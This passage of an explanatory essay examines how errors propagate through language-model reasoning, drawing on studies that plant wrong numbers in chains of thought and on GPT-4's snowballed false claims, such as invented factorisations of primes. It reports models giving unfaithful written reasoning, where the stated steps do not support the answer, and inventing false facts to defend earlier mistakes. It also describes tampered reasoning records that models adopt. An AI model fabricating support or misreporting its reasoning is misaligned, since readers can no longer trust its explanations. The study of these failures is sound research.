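What the formula measures depends on which tokens count as leaving the set of correct answers. If every wrong token counts, including a 38 in place of 36 that the model later corrects, the formula gives only the chance of a text with no errors at all. If only tokens that the model cannot recover from count, recovery is impossible by definition, but *e* then excludes a 38 that the model can still correct and may be far smaller than the ordinary error rate.

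An early reply in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* was that chain of thought already disproves LeCun's claim. A model can write a wrong estimate, revise it and end with the right answer, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute this reply to the writer Gwern.

Another participant defended the weaker claim that a model's output differs slightly from human text at every token, so a long output may end up unlike anything in the training data, and the model then has no examples of how to continue correctly. This person expected grammar to stay correct at any length, because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct text, but expected more trouble with scientific papers, where authors rarely show how they corrected their mistakes. A critic replied that a long text can be a very improbable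 sequence of words and still make sense.

A model can stop using a wrong number without deleting it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) nevertheless repeats the stronger claim that a model cannot itself roll back an early error.

LeCun also still criticises autoregressive prediction. In a debate reported by The Decoder, his opponent, Adam Brown, pointed out that language models can solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. Since then, models have helped to resolve open research problems, including some of Paul Erdős's conjectures (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026, *Close enough?*). Many such results come from systems that make repeated attempts and check them, so they are weak evidence of how accurate a single unchecked answer is. But they do show that the formula poorly describes how people now use these models.

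Miranda proposes to test this by giving a model a checker, such as the proof-checking program Lean, and measuring how success changes with length. The test would compare how well LeCun's formula and a two-state model with recovery, like the recurrence above, fit the results. The post doesn't report any results.

### Do a few tokens carry most of the risk?

Arbuzov and colleagues, who argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens are decisive, replace LeCun's formula with one that has two error rates. If *k* of the *n* tokens are key tokens with error rate *e₁*, and the others have a much lower rate *e₂*, then

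P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e₁*)ᵏ × (1 − *e₂*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

They expect *e₂* to approach zero as the context grows, so reliability would depend almost entirely on *k*. Reliability declines slowly if *k* grows only with the logarithm of *n*, and levels off if *k* stops growing.

Concentrating the errors in a few places does not by itself make an error-free text more likely. If a text has 1,000 tokens and each has a 1% error rate, the chance of no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If all the risk is in 100 key tokens, each must have an error rate of 10% to give the same average, and the chance of no errors is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%.

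The hopeful forecast therefore holds only if *k* grows more slowly than the text, and there is little evidence that it does. The main study the paper relies on found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If that share stays fixed, *k* grows in proportion to *n*, and reliability still falls exponentially. In long multiplication, *k* cannot level off, because multiplying two *m*-digit numbers takes *m*² single-digit products. Doubling the number of digits quadruples the number of products that could be wrong.

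In the simplest form of Raju and Netrapalli's formula, accuracy on a task of length *L* with a noise rate *r* is 1 − exp(−1 / (*r* × *L*²)). With *r* at 0.0001, this gives 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The formula does not require errors to be independent or to concentrate on a few tokens. Its general version fitted the results well when Raju and Netrapalli had three models multiply 7869 by longer and longer numbers.

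### When later steps can see the question

In the recurrence, each step uses only the value before it, but a transformer can also use the question and all its earlier steps. Cui, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*, analyzed the effect of this extra access in a very simple case. A one-layer model is given solved examples in its prompt and has to calculate an intermediate value *z* from an input *x*, then predict a result *y*, which is *z* plus random noise. One version predicts *y* from the intermediate values alone, while the other can also use *x*.

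With many examples, the prediction is approximately

(1 − *w*) × *z* + *w* × *ẑ*,

where *z* is the correct intermediate value, which the model can work out from *x*, and *ẑ* is the value it actually wrote. Without access to *x*, *w* is 1 and any error in *ẑ* passes into the result in full. With access to *x*, the best choice of *w* is below 1. For an input of seven numbers and noise with a variance of 1, it is 0.5, which halves the error.

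Cui and colleagues describe this as a form of self-correction, but it would be a weak one in exact arithmetic. If the correct value is 36 and the model has written 38, their average is 37, which is also wrong. The model has to use 36, and it may not do so even with the earlier text in its context. In the carry experiment, the model used the altered carry even though 3 × 7 = 21 came right before it.

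Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, studied what happens when the question itself changes slightly, for example in its wording. They treat reasoning as repeated updates to an internal state. At each step, any existing difference in the state is multiplied by at most *γ*, and a change of size *δ* in the question adds at most *C* × *δ*. After *K* steps, the difference is at most

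(*A* × *γ*ᴷ + *C* / (1 − *γ*) × (1 − *γ*ᴷ)) × *δ*,

where *A* × *δ* is the largest possible difference after the first step. If *γ* is below 1, the limit for very long reasoning is *C* × *δ* / (1 − *γ*). With *γ* at 0.5 and *C* at 0.2, for example, it is 0.4 × *δ*.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more steps reduce the effect of a change but never remove it. The formula does not seem to establish either point. The bound shrinks with more steps only if *A* is larger than *C* / (1 − *γ*), but both versions of the calculation start from the same state, so *A* can be at most *C*. An upper bound above zero also does not prove that the actual effect is above zero.

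The paper also reports experiments on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in which longer reasoning was associated with more consistent answers. These experiments varied the prompt but did not insert wrong numbers. In arithmetic, *γ* is often above 1, as in any step that multiplies a number by 7.

Raju and Netrapalli describe a different way in which writing out steps can limit errors. Because the model chooses a single token at each step, a small disturbance inside the network doesn't change the text as long as the right digit still has the highest score. If the disturbance is large enough to change the digit, later steps use the wrong digit, and the text doesn't show how close the scores were.

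### Multiplication since 2023

Three-digit multiplication, which GPT-4 often got wrong, is now easy for most leading models. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested models without letting them write any steps. Most solved more than 90% of three-digit problems. Qwen3.5-397B reached 90.6% on four-digit problems after seeing ten examples. Five-digit problems were still too hard without written steps.

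Long multiplication is difficult because each digit can depend on many earlier products. In 47 × 86, the tens digit comes from adding 4 × 6 = 24, 7 × 8 = 56 and the carry of 4 from 7 × 6 = 42. The sum is 84, so the digit is 4 and the next carry is 8. The hundreds digit depends on that carry, and so on all three products, as well as on 4 × 8. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that a model with standard fine-tuning did not learn to use all these products. A model trained with implicit chain of thought, a method that starts with written steps and gradually removes them, did.

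Small models still often get multiplication wrong when they don't write out the steps. Bolton and colleagues tested five of them on nearly 17,000 multiplications and found that accuracy generally fell as the number of carries rose. Qwen3.5-2B solved only 26.5% of three-by-three-digit problems, although its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average.

When the model got the tens digit wrong, its answer still had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. In the highest places of long products, most wrong digits were off by one, which may be due to mistakes with carries. The other Qwen models had a weaker tendency to get the parity right, and the Llama and Gemma models had none.

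Commercial models now often use a calculator or other tool for larger multiplications, as Bolton and colleagues note, but they still make mistakes.

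## When models carry on a planted wrong number and when they recover

The reliability of a long calculation depends largely on *c*, the chance that a model with a wrong value returns to the right one. Researchers estimate a similar quantity by planting errors. They take a worked solution with a correct answer, change one number, delete everything after it and let the model continue. They then check the final answer and read the new text to see how the model reached it.

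Suppose a problem asks how many legs three spiders have, and the experimenters change "3 × 8 = 24" to "3 × 8 = 22". The model may carry the error forward and answer 22. It may write that it made a mistake and recalculate, which is an open recovery. It may also write "22 legs" and then answer 24 without explaining the change. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* and call the last outcome "unfaithful" because the written steps do not support the answer. A plainer name is *silent recovery*.

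Most of the models below write ordinary sentences and can correct a number at any point, unlike the small Qwen model in the carry experiment.

### Early results with GPT-4

Yee and colleagues tested how GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B responded to altered numbers in four sets of word problems. They checked by hand that the answer depended on each altered number, and three annotators read the responses. When they changed a calculated value by up to 3, GPT-4 still reached the right answer in 74% to 79% of cases, depending on the problem set. Claude did so in 62% to 70% and Llama in 42% to 73%.

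GPT-4 and Claude recovered in different ways. On GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math problems, GPT-4 visibly corrected the planted number in 52% of its responses, by pointing out the mistake, redoing the calculation or writing the right number. Claude recovered in 70% of its responses but visibly corrected the number in only 3%, so nearly all its recoveries showed no correction.

The models recovered more often from larger errors. When the researchers added 1 to a value in the GSM8K solutions, Llama recovered 32% of the time, compared with 79% when they added 101. GPT-4's rate rose from 79% to 98%. Adding 101 usually produces an absurd value in a grade-school problem, such as 125 legs for three spiders instead of 24, which most readers would question.

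Typos elsewhere in the text also helped Claude recover. When the researchers replaced ten characters in the words before the error, leaving the calculation intact, its recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 70% to 99%, again almost entirely through silent recoveries. Telling the model to watch for mistakes raised the rate only to 77%.

The most useful result for understanding cascades concerns what the context says about the right value. With GPT-4, the researchers compared three kinds of planted error:

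| Planted error | Recovery on GSM8K | Range over the four problem sets |
|---|---|---|
| wrong copy of a number given earlier | 95% | 95–99% |
| wrong result of a new calculation | 79% | 74–79% |
| wrong result that the text then repeats | 26% | 26–54% |

A model can fix a wrong copy by rereading the original, but it has to redo the calculation to fix a wrong result. Once the text repeats that result, the context contains two matching copies of the wrong number. The simple recurrence treats *c* as constant, but these figures suggest that *c* falls once a wrong value is used. The comparison is slightly uneven, because only some solutions use a calculated value twice.

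Recovery can also be partial. In one problem, GPT-4 had to find the total money held by three girls. Carmen has \$100. Samantha's amount is \$25 higher, which makes \$125, and Daisy's is another \$50 above that. The researchers changed Samantha's \$125 to \$123 in two places. GPT-4 calculated Daisy's amount from the wrong number, giving \$173, but used the correct \$125 for Samantha in the final sum without noting the correction. Its total was therefore \$398 instead of \$400.

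### Easy and hard problems

Jia and Mu, in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether difficulty decides if a model uses what it has written. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. They kept only problems that it had solved correctly in at least three steps, and sorted its continuations into three classes:

- In *error propagation*, the model follows the altered step and reaches a wrong answer.
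- In *self-correction*, the text shows that the model saw the altered claim and rejected it.
- In *silent bypass*, the model goes on with correct reasoning and does not react to the change.

These classes do not exactly match the earlier ones. If a model redoes a sum correctly without mentioning the error, Yee and colleagues count that as a visible repair, but it is a silent bypass under Jia and Mu's definition.

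The researchers changed numbers by varying amounts in GSM8K solutions and in multistep arithmetic, a set of long expressions with nested brackets. The table gives the share of continuations in which the error reached the answer.

| Original number *n* becomes | Grade-school problems | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| *n* + 1 | 6.1% | 68.1% |
| 2*n* | 5.9% | 66.4% |
| 2*n* + 3 | 8.6% | 64.5% |

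The rate depended heavily on the task and hardly at all on the size of the change. The paper reports a sixteenfold difference between multistep arithmetic and grade-school problems, but its grade-school rate of 3.9% includes solutions where the researchers swapped a plus for a minus or made a similar change. With changed numbers alone, the rate on multistep arithmetic was about 7 to 11 times as high.

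A likely reason is that the model does not need easy intermediate values to be written down. If it can work out 3 × 8 from the question while it writes the next line, changing the written 24 has little effect. With a long expression, the model cannot redo all the earlier steps in one run of the network, so it has to rely on the written value. Jia and Mu conclude that models depend on their written steps as problems approach the limit of their ability.

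Some of the difference may simply depend on whether the question contains the right number. In the paper's grade-school example, the altered number is one that the question gives, so the model can read the right number again. GPT-4 almost always recovered from that kind of error. In a nested expression, most values after the first few steps do not appear in the question. In hard problems, then, the right value may be both harder to recalculate and missing from the text.

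The effect of a planted error depends on its form as well as on the difficulty of the task. In multistep arithmetic, false statements in words, such as a confident claim that a wrong answer is correct, led to a wrong answer in 18.6% of cases, compared with 64.5% for altered numbers. The wrong information did the most harm when it replaced a value that the next step needed.

Jia and Mu nevertheless attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explained to difficulty, and only 0.8% to the kind of alteration. The hardest category contained only numerical changes, so the analysis could not separate the two influences there. With that category merged with the other hard tasks, difficulty still accounted for 97% of the explained variation. For arithmetic, the direct comparison of 18.6% with 64.5% is more informative.

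How hard a problem is depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B solved 55% of the grade-school problems, while Gemma solved 87%. Llama also carried on planted errors more often than Gemma, 12% of the time on those problems and about 78% of the time on multistep arithmetic.

The rates of error propagation are fairly reliable because they depend mainly on whether the final answer is wrong. Two people labelled 500 continuations and agreed every time on which ones propagated the error. The split between self-correction and silent bypass is much less reliable. Another language model did most of the labelling, and the share of correct continuations it labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the wording of its instructions. The human annotators changed most of its self-correction labels to silent bypass.

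A right answer also does not always mean that the model avoided the error. In one example, Yee and colleagues planted the claim that "not True" is True, and the model had to evaluate "not True and False". It used the correct value and got False, but the planted value would also have given False, because anything combined with False by "and" is False. The researchers excluded such cases by checking each error by hand.

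### Results across thirteen models

Larger models appear to be less affected by planted errors on grade-school math problems. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first part of a GSM8K solution and asked them to finish it. Each model did this for 100 problems, once from a correct start and once from a start with one wrong result, such as 9 × 4 = 15.

| Model | Accuracy with correct start | Accuracy with wrong start | Change in points |
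|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% | −58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% | −56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% | −35 |
| Ministral 8B | 98% | 69% | −29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% | −25 |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 89% | −8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% | −7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 92% | −6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99% | 94% | −5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 95% | −4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% | −3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% | +1 |
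| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% | +1 |

The models lost 18 points on average, and the five at the top of the table accounted for most of the loss. With 100 problems per model, differences of a few points among the others could easily be due to chance. The larger models are also mostly newer, and their developers trained them differently, so size may not be the only cause. The paper's analysis uses outside estimates of the sizes of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

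In the examples, models responded to the planted error in different ways. GPT-4o-mini received the line "42 + 14 = 54", halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash received "40 − 7 = \$89", called it a typo and continued with \$33. On the same problem, Mistral Large first proposed reviewing the partial solution, then recalculated everything correctly without identifying the mistake.

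The best models' small losses may be due more to easy problems than to careful checking of numbers. Grade-school arithmetic is very easy for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemma also resisted most planted errors on problems that were easy for it. A fairer test would be to plant errors in problems near the limit of each model's ability.

Recovery rates from different experiments are hard to compare, even for the same model. Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points in Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment, but Jia and Mu found that errors reached its answer in only 12% of grade-school cases. Jia and Mu altered solutions that the model had written itself, whereas Aravindan and Kejriwal supplied the short solutions that come with the problem set. Jia and Mu also swapped operators and changed numbers from the question, and both changes may be easier to repair than a wrong result.

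The other alterations lowered scores less. Changing the units partway through, for example from minutes to seconds, lowered them by an average of 9 points. Some of that drop may not reflect real mistakes, because the altered value was still mathematically right and many questions did not say which unit to use. Leaving out steps lowered scores by 2 points, and adding irrelevant steps barely changed them.

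In another test, the researchers left the correct equation in place and added that the problem's author believed a false one. Scores fell by only 3 points on average, but in one example the false equation led to a new error without being carried forward. In that problem, a person did 30 squats yesterday and adds 5 each day, so the correct number for the day after tomorrow is 45. When told that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4, Ministral 8B did not use the 4. It treated the daily increase as growing by 5 each day and answered 60. Comparing the planted value with the model's later numbers would miss this effect.

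### Whether early or late errors do more harm

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, reported that late errors do more harm than early ones, a pattern they call "late-stage fragility". Many researchers expect the reverse, because more steps depend on an early error. The team planted errors in correct GSM8K solutions, either changing a number or reversing an operator (for example, from plus to minus), and let Qwen2.5-7B continue.

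| Steps in the solution | Altered step | Kind of error | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | number | 95.8% | 81.1% |
| 4 | 3 | number | 95.8% | 66.2% |
| 4 | 4 | number | 95.8% | 44.1% |
| 2 | 2 | operator | 98.9% | 54.9% |
| 3 | 2 | operator | 96.2% | 78.3% |
| 3 | 3 | operator | 96.2% | 39.4% |

In the operator results, an error in step 2 caused a 44-point drop when step 2 was the last step, but only an 18-point drop when another step followed. The error was in the same position both times, so the size of the drop seems to depend on whether any steps remained. This explanation is simpler than the one Zhang and colleagues suggest, which is that a model becomes committed to its line of reasoning as it goes on and loses the ability to reconsider.

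The result of the last step is normally the answer. In the paper's example, a baker makes 120 cookies, sells a quarter of them and bakes 30 more. If a planted error makes the quarter 25 instead of 30, the model still has two calculations to do and may recheck the division. If the planted error is "90 + 30 = 115" in the last step, no calculations remain, and the model can recover only by rechecking a solution that looks finished.

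Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Jia and Mu found that earlier errors did more damage. Errors led to wrong answers in 33.5% of cases when they came a quarter of the way through a solution, 27.4% halfway and 22.5% three quarters of the way. The model normally had at least one more step to write after these points, so the comparison largely leaves out the last step, where Zhang and colleagues saw the greatest damage. It also combines arithmetic with knowledge and logic questions, in which a false statement near the start can affect the whole argument.

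The evidence for both trends is mixed. Jia and Mu's rate rose from about 20% with one or two steps left to 41% with nine or more, but solutions with many steps left may also come from harder problems. Among solutions with three or four steps left, the rates were 29% for early errors, 23% for middle ones and 31% for late ones. An appendix to *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* reports losses of about 60 points for wrong numbers in steps 2, 3 and 4 alike, which contradicts the steep rise in the main results. The paper does not explain the difference.

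*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy drops substantially when a model's first reasoning step is wrong. The researchers built that step from the conclusion of a complete solution and altered it slightly, so the test measures the effect of starting with a wrong conclusion. One wrong intermediate value may have a different effect.

Much of the disagreement about the position of an error comes from asking different questions. If a model never recovers, one wrong value in a necessary step ruins the answer wherever it occurs, although an early error makes more lines wrong. Position affects the final answer only if it changes the chance of recovery or of further mistakes. Most failed competition solutions go wrong in the first third of the text, but this finding concerns where errors arise, not how much harm each one does. An error in the last step is clearly hard to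 undo. For earlier steps, the evidence does not settle whether position matters when problems are equally hard.

### Thinking models and their own mistakes

Thinking models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, have more opportunity to reconsider. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested several open models by altering their reasoning in seven ways. The models usually recovered, larger ones more reliably, and early changes did more harm than late ones. Recovery could take much more text, with some changes making the chain of thought more than three times as long. Paraphrasing the reasoning removed expressions of doubt and lowered accuracy, which suggests that phrases such as "wait" help a model recheck its work.

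The thinking model in Jia and Mu's experiment, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters, carried planted errors forward in 5% of grade-school cases. Its rate on the hard reasoning tasks was 17%, compared with 41% for Gemma. The researchers planted the errors in the explanation that the model writes after its thinking, when it had already worked through the problem. If that earlier work was still in the context, the model could have copied the right value from it.

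Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, instead put a wrong calculation at the start of the thinking text. They checked the result the model reached while thinking separately from its final answer. Qwen3-4B corrected the error while thinking in 43% of GSM8K cases and 82% of cases from MATH500, a harder set of competition problems. In another 20% of GSM8K cases and 11% of MATH500 cases, its thinking ended with a wrong result but its final answer was right.

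Three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models behaved very differently. On GSM8K, they corrected the error while thinking in fewer than 6% of cases, yet in 55% to 78% of their runs, the final answer was right even though the thinking reached a wrong result. In one case, the planted error was 3 + 4 = 6. The model's thinking ended at \$20, but its final answer was the correct \$18.

Phan and colleagues see silent recoveries as a hidden ability to detect errors. They repeated the test on new problems, in case the models had memorised the answers, and hid the question, in case the models had solved it again from scratch. Silent recoveries still occurred. These tests don't rule out that the model simply repeats some of the arithmetic while writing the final answer and gets 3 + 4 right the second time.

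The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished silent recoveries from normal correct answers. When they translated it into words, the closest matches included "wait", "nope" and "actually". The pattern affects recovery, since strengthening it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to just over 50%.

Recovery from natural errors was much rarer. On unaltered GSM8K problems, the four models seldom reached a wrong result while thinking, but when they did, the final answer was right only about 5% to 11% of the time. Some of these percentages come from a handful of cases, and they leave out errors that the models corrected before they finished thinking, but the gap between planted and natural errors is still large. Experimenters plant errors in easy steps as well as hard ones, whereas a model's own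 errors tend to occur on steps it is unable to get right. The recovery rate from planted errors therefore probably overestimates *c* in ordinary use.

Models also make many errors on their own that a planted wrong number does not imitate. Yee and colleagues examined 74 faulty GPT-4 solutions and found that only 7 contained a calculation error that the model then carried forward.

Thinking helps models recover from natural errors on some tasks but not on others. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares thinking models with ordinary ones on solutions that contained at least one detected failure. Thinking models reached the right answer two to three times as often on tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, but ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning.

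*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four open models, three of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters, solved fewer than 40% of problems even after the researchers showed them where the error was. Inserting an expression of low confidence into the text did steer the models away from wrong paths, but they seldom produced such expressions themselves at the right moment.

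*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, recovered from 55% of 1,202 errors on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and from 33% of 201 errors on web tasks. Recovery typically took two steps. These rates are not directly comparable with those for arithmetic, because an agent can often see the effect of a wrong action on the screen, while a wrong sum produces no such feedback.

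### Tampered reasoning and false premises

An attacker or a faulty tool could also put wrong numbers into a model's context. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) gave thinking models a record of their supposed earlier reasoning, with one or more digits of the result changed. All the models could solve the problems without the altered record.

In one case, the task was to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. DeepSeek-R1 worked through the multiplication again and reached the last addition:

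159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082.

The correct sum is 159,973,388,714,262, but the model wrote 159,973,389,714,262, the number in the altered record. It had the right inputs but made a new local error that matched the planted result. The model redid the whole calculation, so a lack of further steps cannot explain the error. The planted number seems to have influenced the addition directly.

On six word problems, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the altered result every time, while o3-mini never did. Telling a model that its earlier reasoning was wrong helped in some cases but not others. The test sets were very small because people had to check the reasoning by hand, and all these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results show that the problem can occur but not how common it is now.

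A false premise from the user is harder to detect than a changed number in the working. If the question gives 3 apples and the solution later has 7, the model can catch the error by comparing the two. But if the question itself contains a wrong formula, every later step can be consistent with it, and the model can catch the mistake only by drawing on its general knowledge.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, tested models on mathematics problems with false premises. Even when told to correct false information, the models did so less than half the time, although they had the knowledge to recognise it. Accuracy fell by 10% to 72%, and by 4% to 20% for thinking models. Corrections worked best early in the reasoning, before many steps had used the false information.

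## How a wrong answer about a prime number breeds false explanations

A model can also supply the false premise itself. In 2023, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factorisation, but 9677 is prime and 13 × 745 is 9685. When researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it does not. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024) uses this as its main example of a snowballed hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact to support an earlier mistake.

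GPT-4 invented similar factorisations for other primes:

| Prime | GPT-4's factorisation | Actual product |
|---|---|---|
| 9677 | 13 × 745 | 9685 |
| 9791 | 13 × 751 | 9763 |
| 10733 | 3 × 3577 | 10731 |

Each product is within 0.3% of the prime but has the wrong last digit, which is normally one of the easiest for a model to get right. GPT-4 seems to have produced numbers of about the right size without doing the multiplication.

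### Three sets of questions

Zhang and colleagues prepared three sets of 500 yes/no questions. Within each set, the correct answer is always the same, so a wrong answer calls for a particular kind of false claim:

- **Primes:** Is this number prime? The numbers are random primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer is always yes. A model that says no should offer a false factorisation.
- **Senators:** Did any US senator represent a certain state and attend a certain college? The answer is always no. A model that says yes should name someone who does not fit.
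- **Flights:** Given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one city to another? The answer is always no. A model that says yes should describe a route with a flight that does not exist.

In one flight question, GPT-4 proposed the route F–H–K–G–B–I. The list included four of the route's five flights but not the one from K to G, which was needed to connect two separate groups of cities.

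In answer to a question about senators, GPT-4 named John P. Hale of New Hampshire as a graduate of the University of Pennsylvania. It then correctly wrote that he had graduated from Bowdoin College, but added that he later attended Pennsylvania's law school. In a new conversation, it gave his college as Bowdoin, not Pennsylvania.

For each wrong answer, the researchers took the supporting claim and asked the same model about it in a new session. They counted the claim as snowballed only if the model rejected it there, because a model that repeated the claim might have lacked the knowledge. For example, GPT-4 said in both sessions that Senator Willis Smith had attended Dartmouth College, which he had not.

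### How often the models recognised their false claims

The table shows how often each model answered wrongly and how many of its false claims it later rejected. The averages weight each set of questions equally.

| Model | Wrong answers | Rejected: primes | Rejected: senators | Rejected: flights | Rejected: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 37% | 69% | 97% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 93% | 74% | 94% | 87% |
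| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 67% | 87% | 97% | 97% | 94% |

The average for GPT-3.5 hides a large difference between tasks. It rejected almost all its invented flights but accepted most of its false factorisations a second time. (Its 69% for senators may be slightly too high, since the paper's counts, 98 of 153, give 64%.)

The results for primes are hard to interpret because every number in the set is prime, so "no" is always the wrong answer to the original question and the right answer to the follow-up about a factor. A model that tends to say no would make many errors and then appear to recognise them all. Something like this may have happened when the researchers repeated the test in March 2024. GPT-3.5 called 95% of the primes composite, up from 68%, and rejected 99% of its false factorisations, up from 37%. Adding composite numbers would have shown whether the model could tell real factors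 from false ones.

The other two sets are less open to this objection because in those the model had to answer yes to the original question and no to the follow-up.

### Answering before reasoning

Zhang and colleagues propose two causes that work together, one of which is early commitment to an answer. GPT-4 began its answer with "Yes" or "No" 95.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 98.4% of the time. The explanation that follows must then either agree with that word or contradict it. The researchers suspect that models learn to agree because people usually delete their mistakes before publishing, so training text contains few examples of writers correcting themselves. GPT-4 did admit its mistake in a small number of cases.

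The other proposed cause is that the questions require more consecutive steps than a model can do before it writes its first word. If it has to answer immediately, it will sometimes guess wrong.

For this second cause, the researchers rely on a theorem that Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved about a single run of a transformer. The theorem assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that, for an input of *n* tokens, each internal value has at most about log *n* bits. The argument then goes as follows:

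1. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can do everything that one run of such a transformer can do. Its gates check whether at least, or at most, a certain number of their inputs are on. The problems that circuits of this kind can solve at a reasonable size form a class called TC⁰.
2. Graph connectivity, the problem of whether a path joins two points in a network, is one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with very little memory. Those problems form the class L.
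3. If connectivity were in TC⁰, every problem in L would be too. A standard conjecture says that this is not so.
4. If the conjecture is true, no transformer of fixed depth can solve connectivity for networks of every size in a single run.

The last step does not apply to small networks, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), they later calculated that 32 layers are enough in principle for networks of up to 128 points. The flight questions have only 14 cities, and no real route in them has more than two flights, so the theorem does not explain why GPT-4 got them wrong.

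For primes, the argument is weaker still. Zhang and colleagues note that testing for primes cannot be in TC⁰ unless it is also in L, but this alone rules nothing out, because every problem in TC⁰ is also in L. Testing a number below 20,000 takes at most 34 divisions by primes, and none of these divisions depends on another. There is no such theorem for the senator questions.

The results better fit the more modest explanation that the models had not learned to answer these questions in one step, whether or not a transformer could. Writing out steps removes the theoretical limit anyway. *Let Me Think!* (2025) proves that a transformer can solve a version of the connectivity problem at any size if its chain of thought is long enough. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) also cites a 2024 study in which frontier models solved connectivity problems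 on small networks almost perfectly.

### What changed when the models reasoned first

If early commitment is the problem, reasoning before answering should help. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question. The table shows how many of the 1,500 answers were wrong and how many of those contained a snowballed claim.

| Model | Wrong, original prompt | Wrong, step by step | Snowballed, original prompt | Snowballed, step by step |
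|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 902 | 141 | 619 | 123 |
| GPT-4 | 1,251 | 58 | 1,086 | 55 |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 1,000 | 1,003 | 946 | 937 |

With the prompt, GPT-4 made about 95% fewer errors, yet the share of its wrong answers with a snowballed claim rose from 87% to 95%. Both can happen because the prompt mainly affects how often the model makes a first mistake and has much less effect on what it writes afterwards. The questions also make a high share likely. Describing a route between unconnected cities requires inventing a flight, so nearly every wrong answer with an explanation must include a false claim. The share then depends mostly on whether the model later identifies that claim as false.

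An error in the reasoning can lead to further errors. In one question about flights, GPT-3.5 wrote that there were three flights from city E, although the list had only two. It then named three, including an invented flight to city C, and chose that one as the next leg of the route. In a separate session, it correctly identified the flight as nonexistent.

The instruction to think step by step worked less well when a question had three parts, such as whether any of three numbers is not prime. GPT-3.5 still got 60% of these questions wrong, and GPT-4 got 57% wrong. The researchers read the answers and found that the models had again committed to an answer too early. Even on the simple questions, LLaMA2 did not benefit consistently. It made fewer mistakes about senators and flights but more about primes.

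Changing how the software picks tokens made little difference. *Temperature* controls how random the choice is. Raising it from 0 to 0.9 lowered GPT-4's error rate only from 83% to 82%, and the share of snowballed claims from 87% to 85%. The researchers also tried *beam search*, which develops several possible answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones, so an answer that starts correctly could overtake one that starts with a mistake. With ten parallel answers, LLaMA2's error rate on primes fell from 50% to 35%, but its error rate on senators rose from 53% to 73%, and its average error rate did not change.

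### Inventing a claim or calculating a value

A snowballed claim differs from a propagated error in arithmetic. When a model adds 15 to a wrong 38, the first error fully determines the result. The answer "not prime" implies that factors exist but not which ones, so GPT-4's factorisation, 13 × 745, was a new mistake made to fit the old one. It could have written 7 × 1382 instead.

The two kinds of error therefore need different checks and different repairs. Someone who looks only at "38 + 15 = 53" will find nothing wrong, but "13 × 745 = 9677" is false on its own. After correcting 38 to 36, the model can redo the later sums, but after correcting "not prime" to "prime", it has to drop the false factorisation because no correct one can replace it.

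The closest arithmetic parallel is DeepSeek-R1's long multiplication, where a new error in the last addition matched the altered record.

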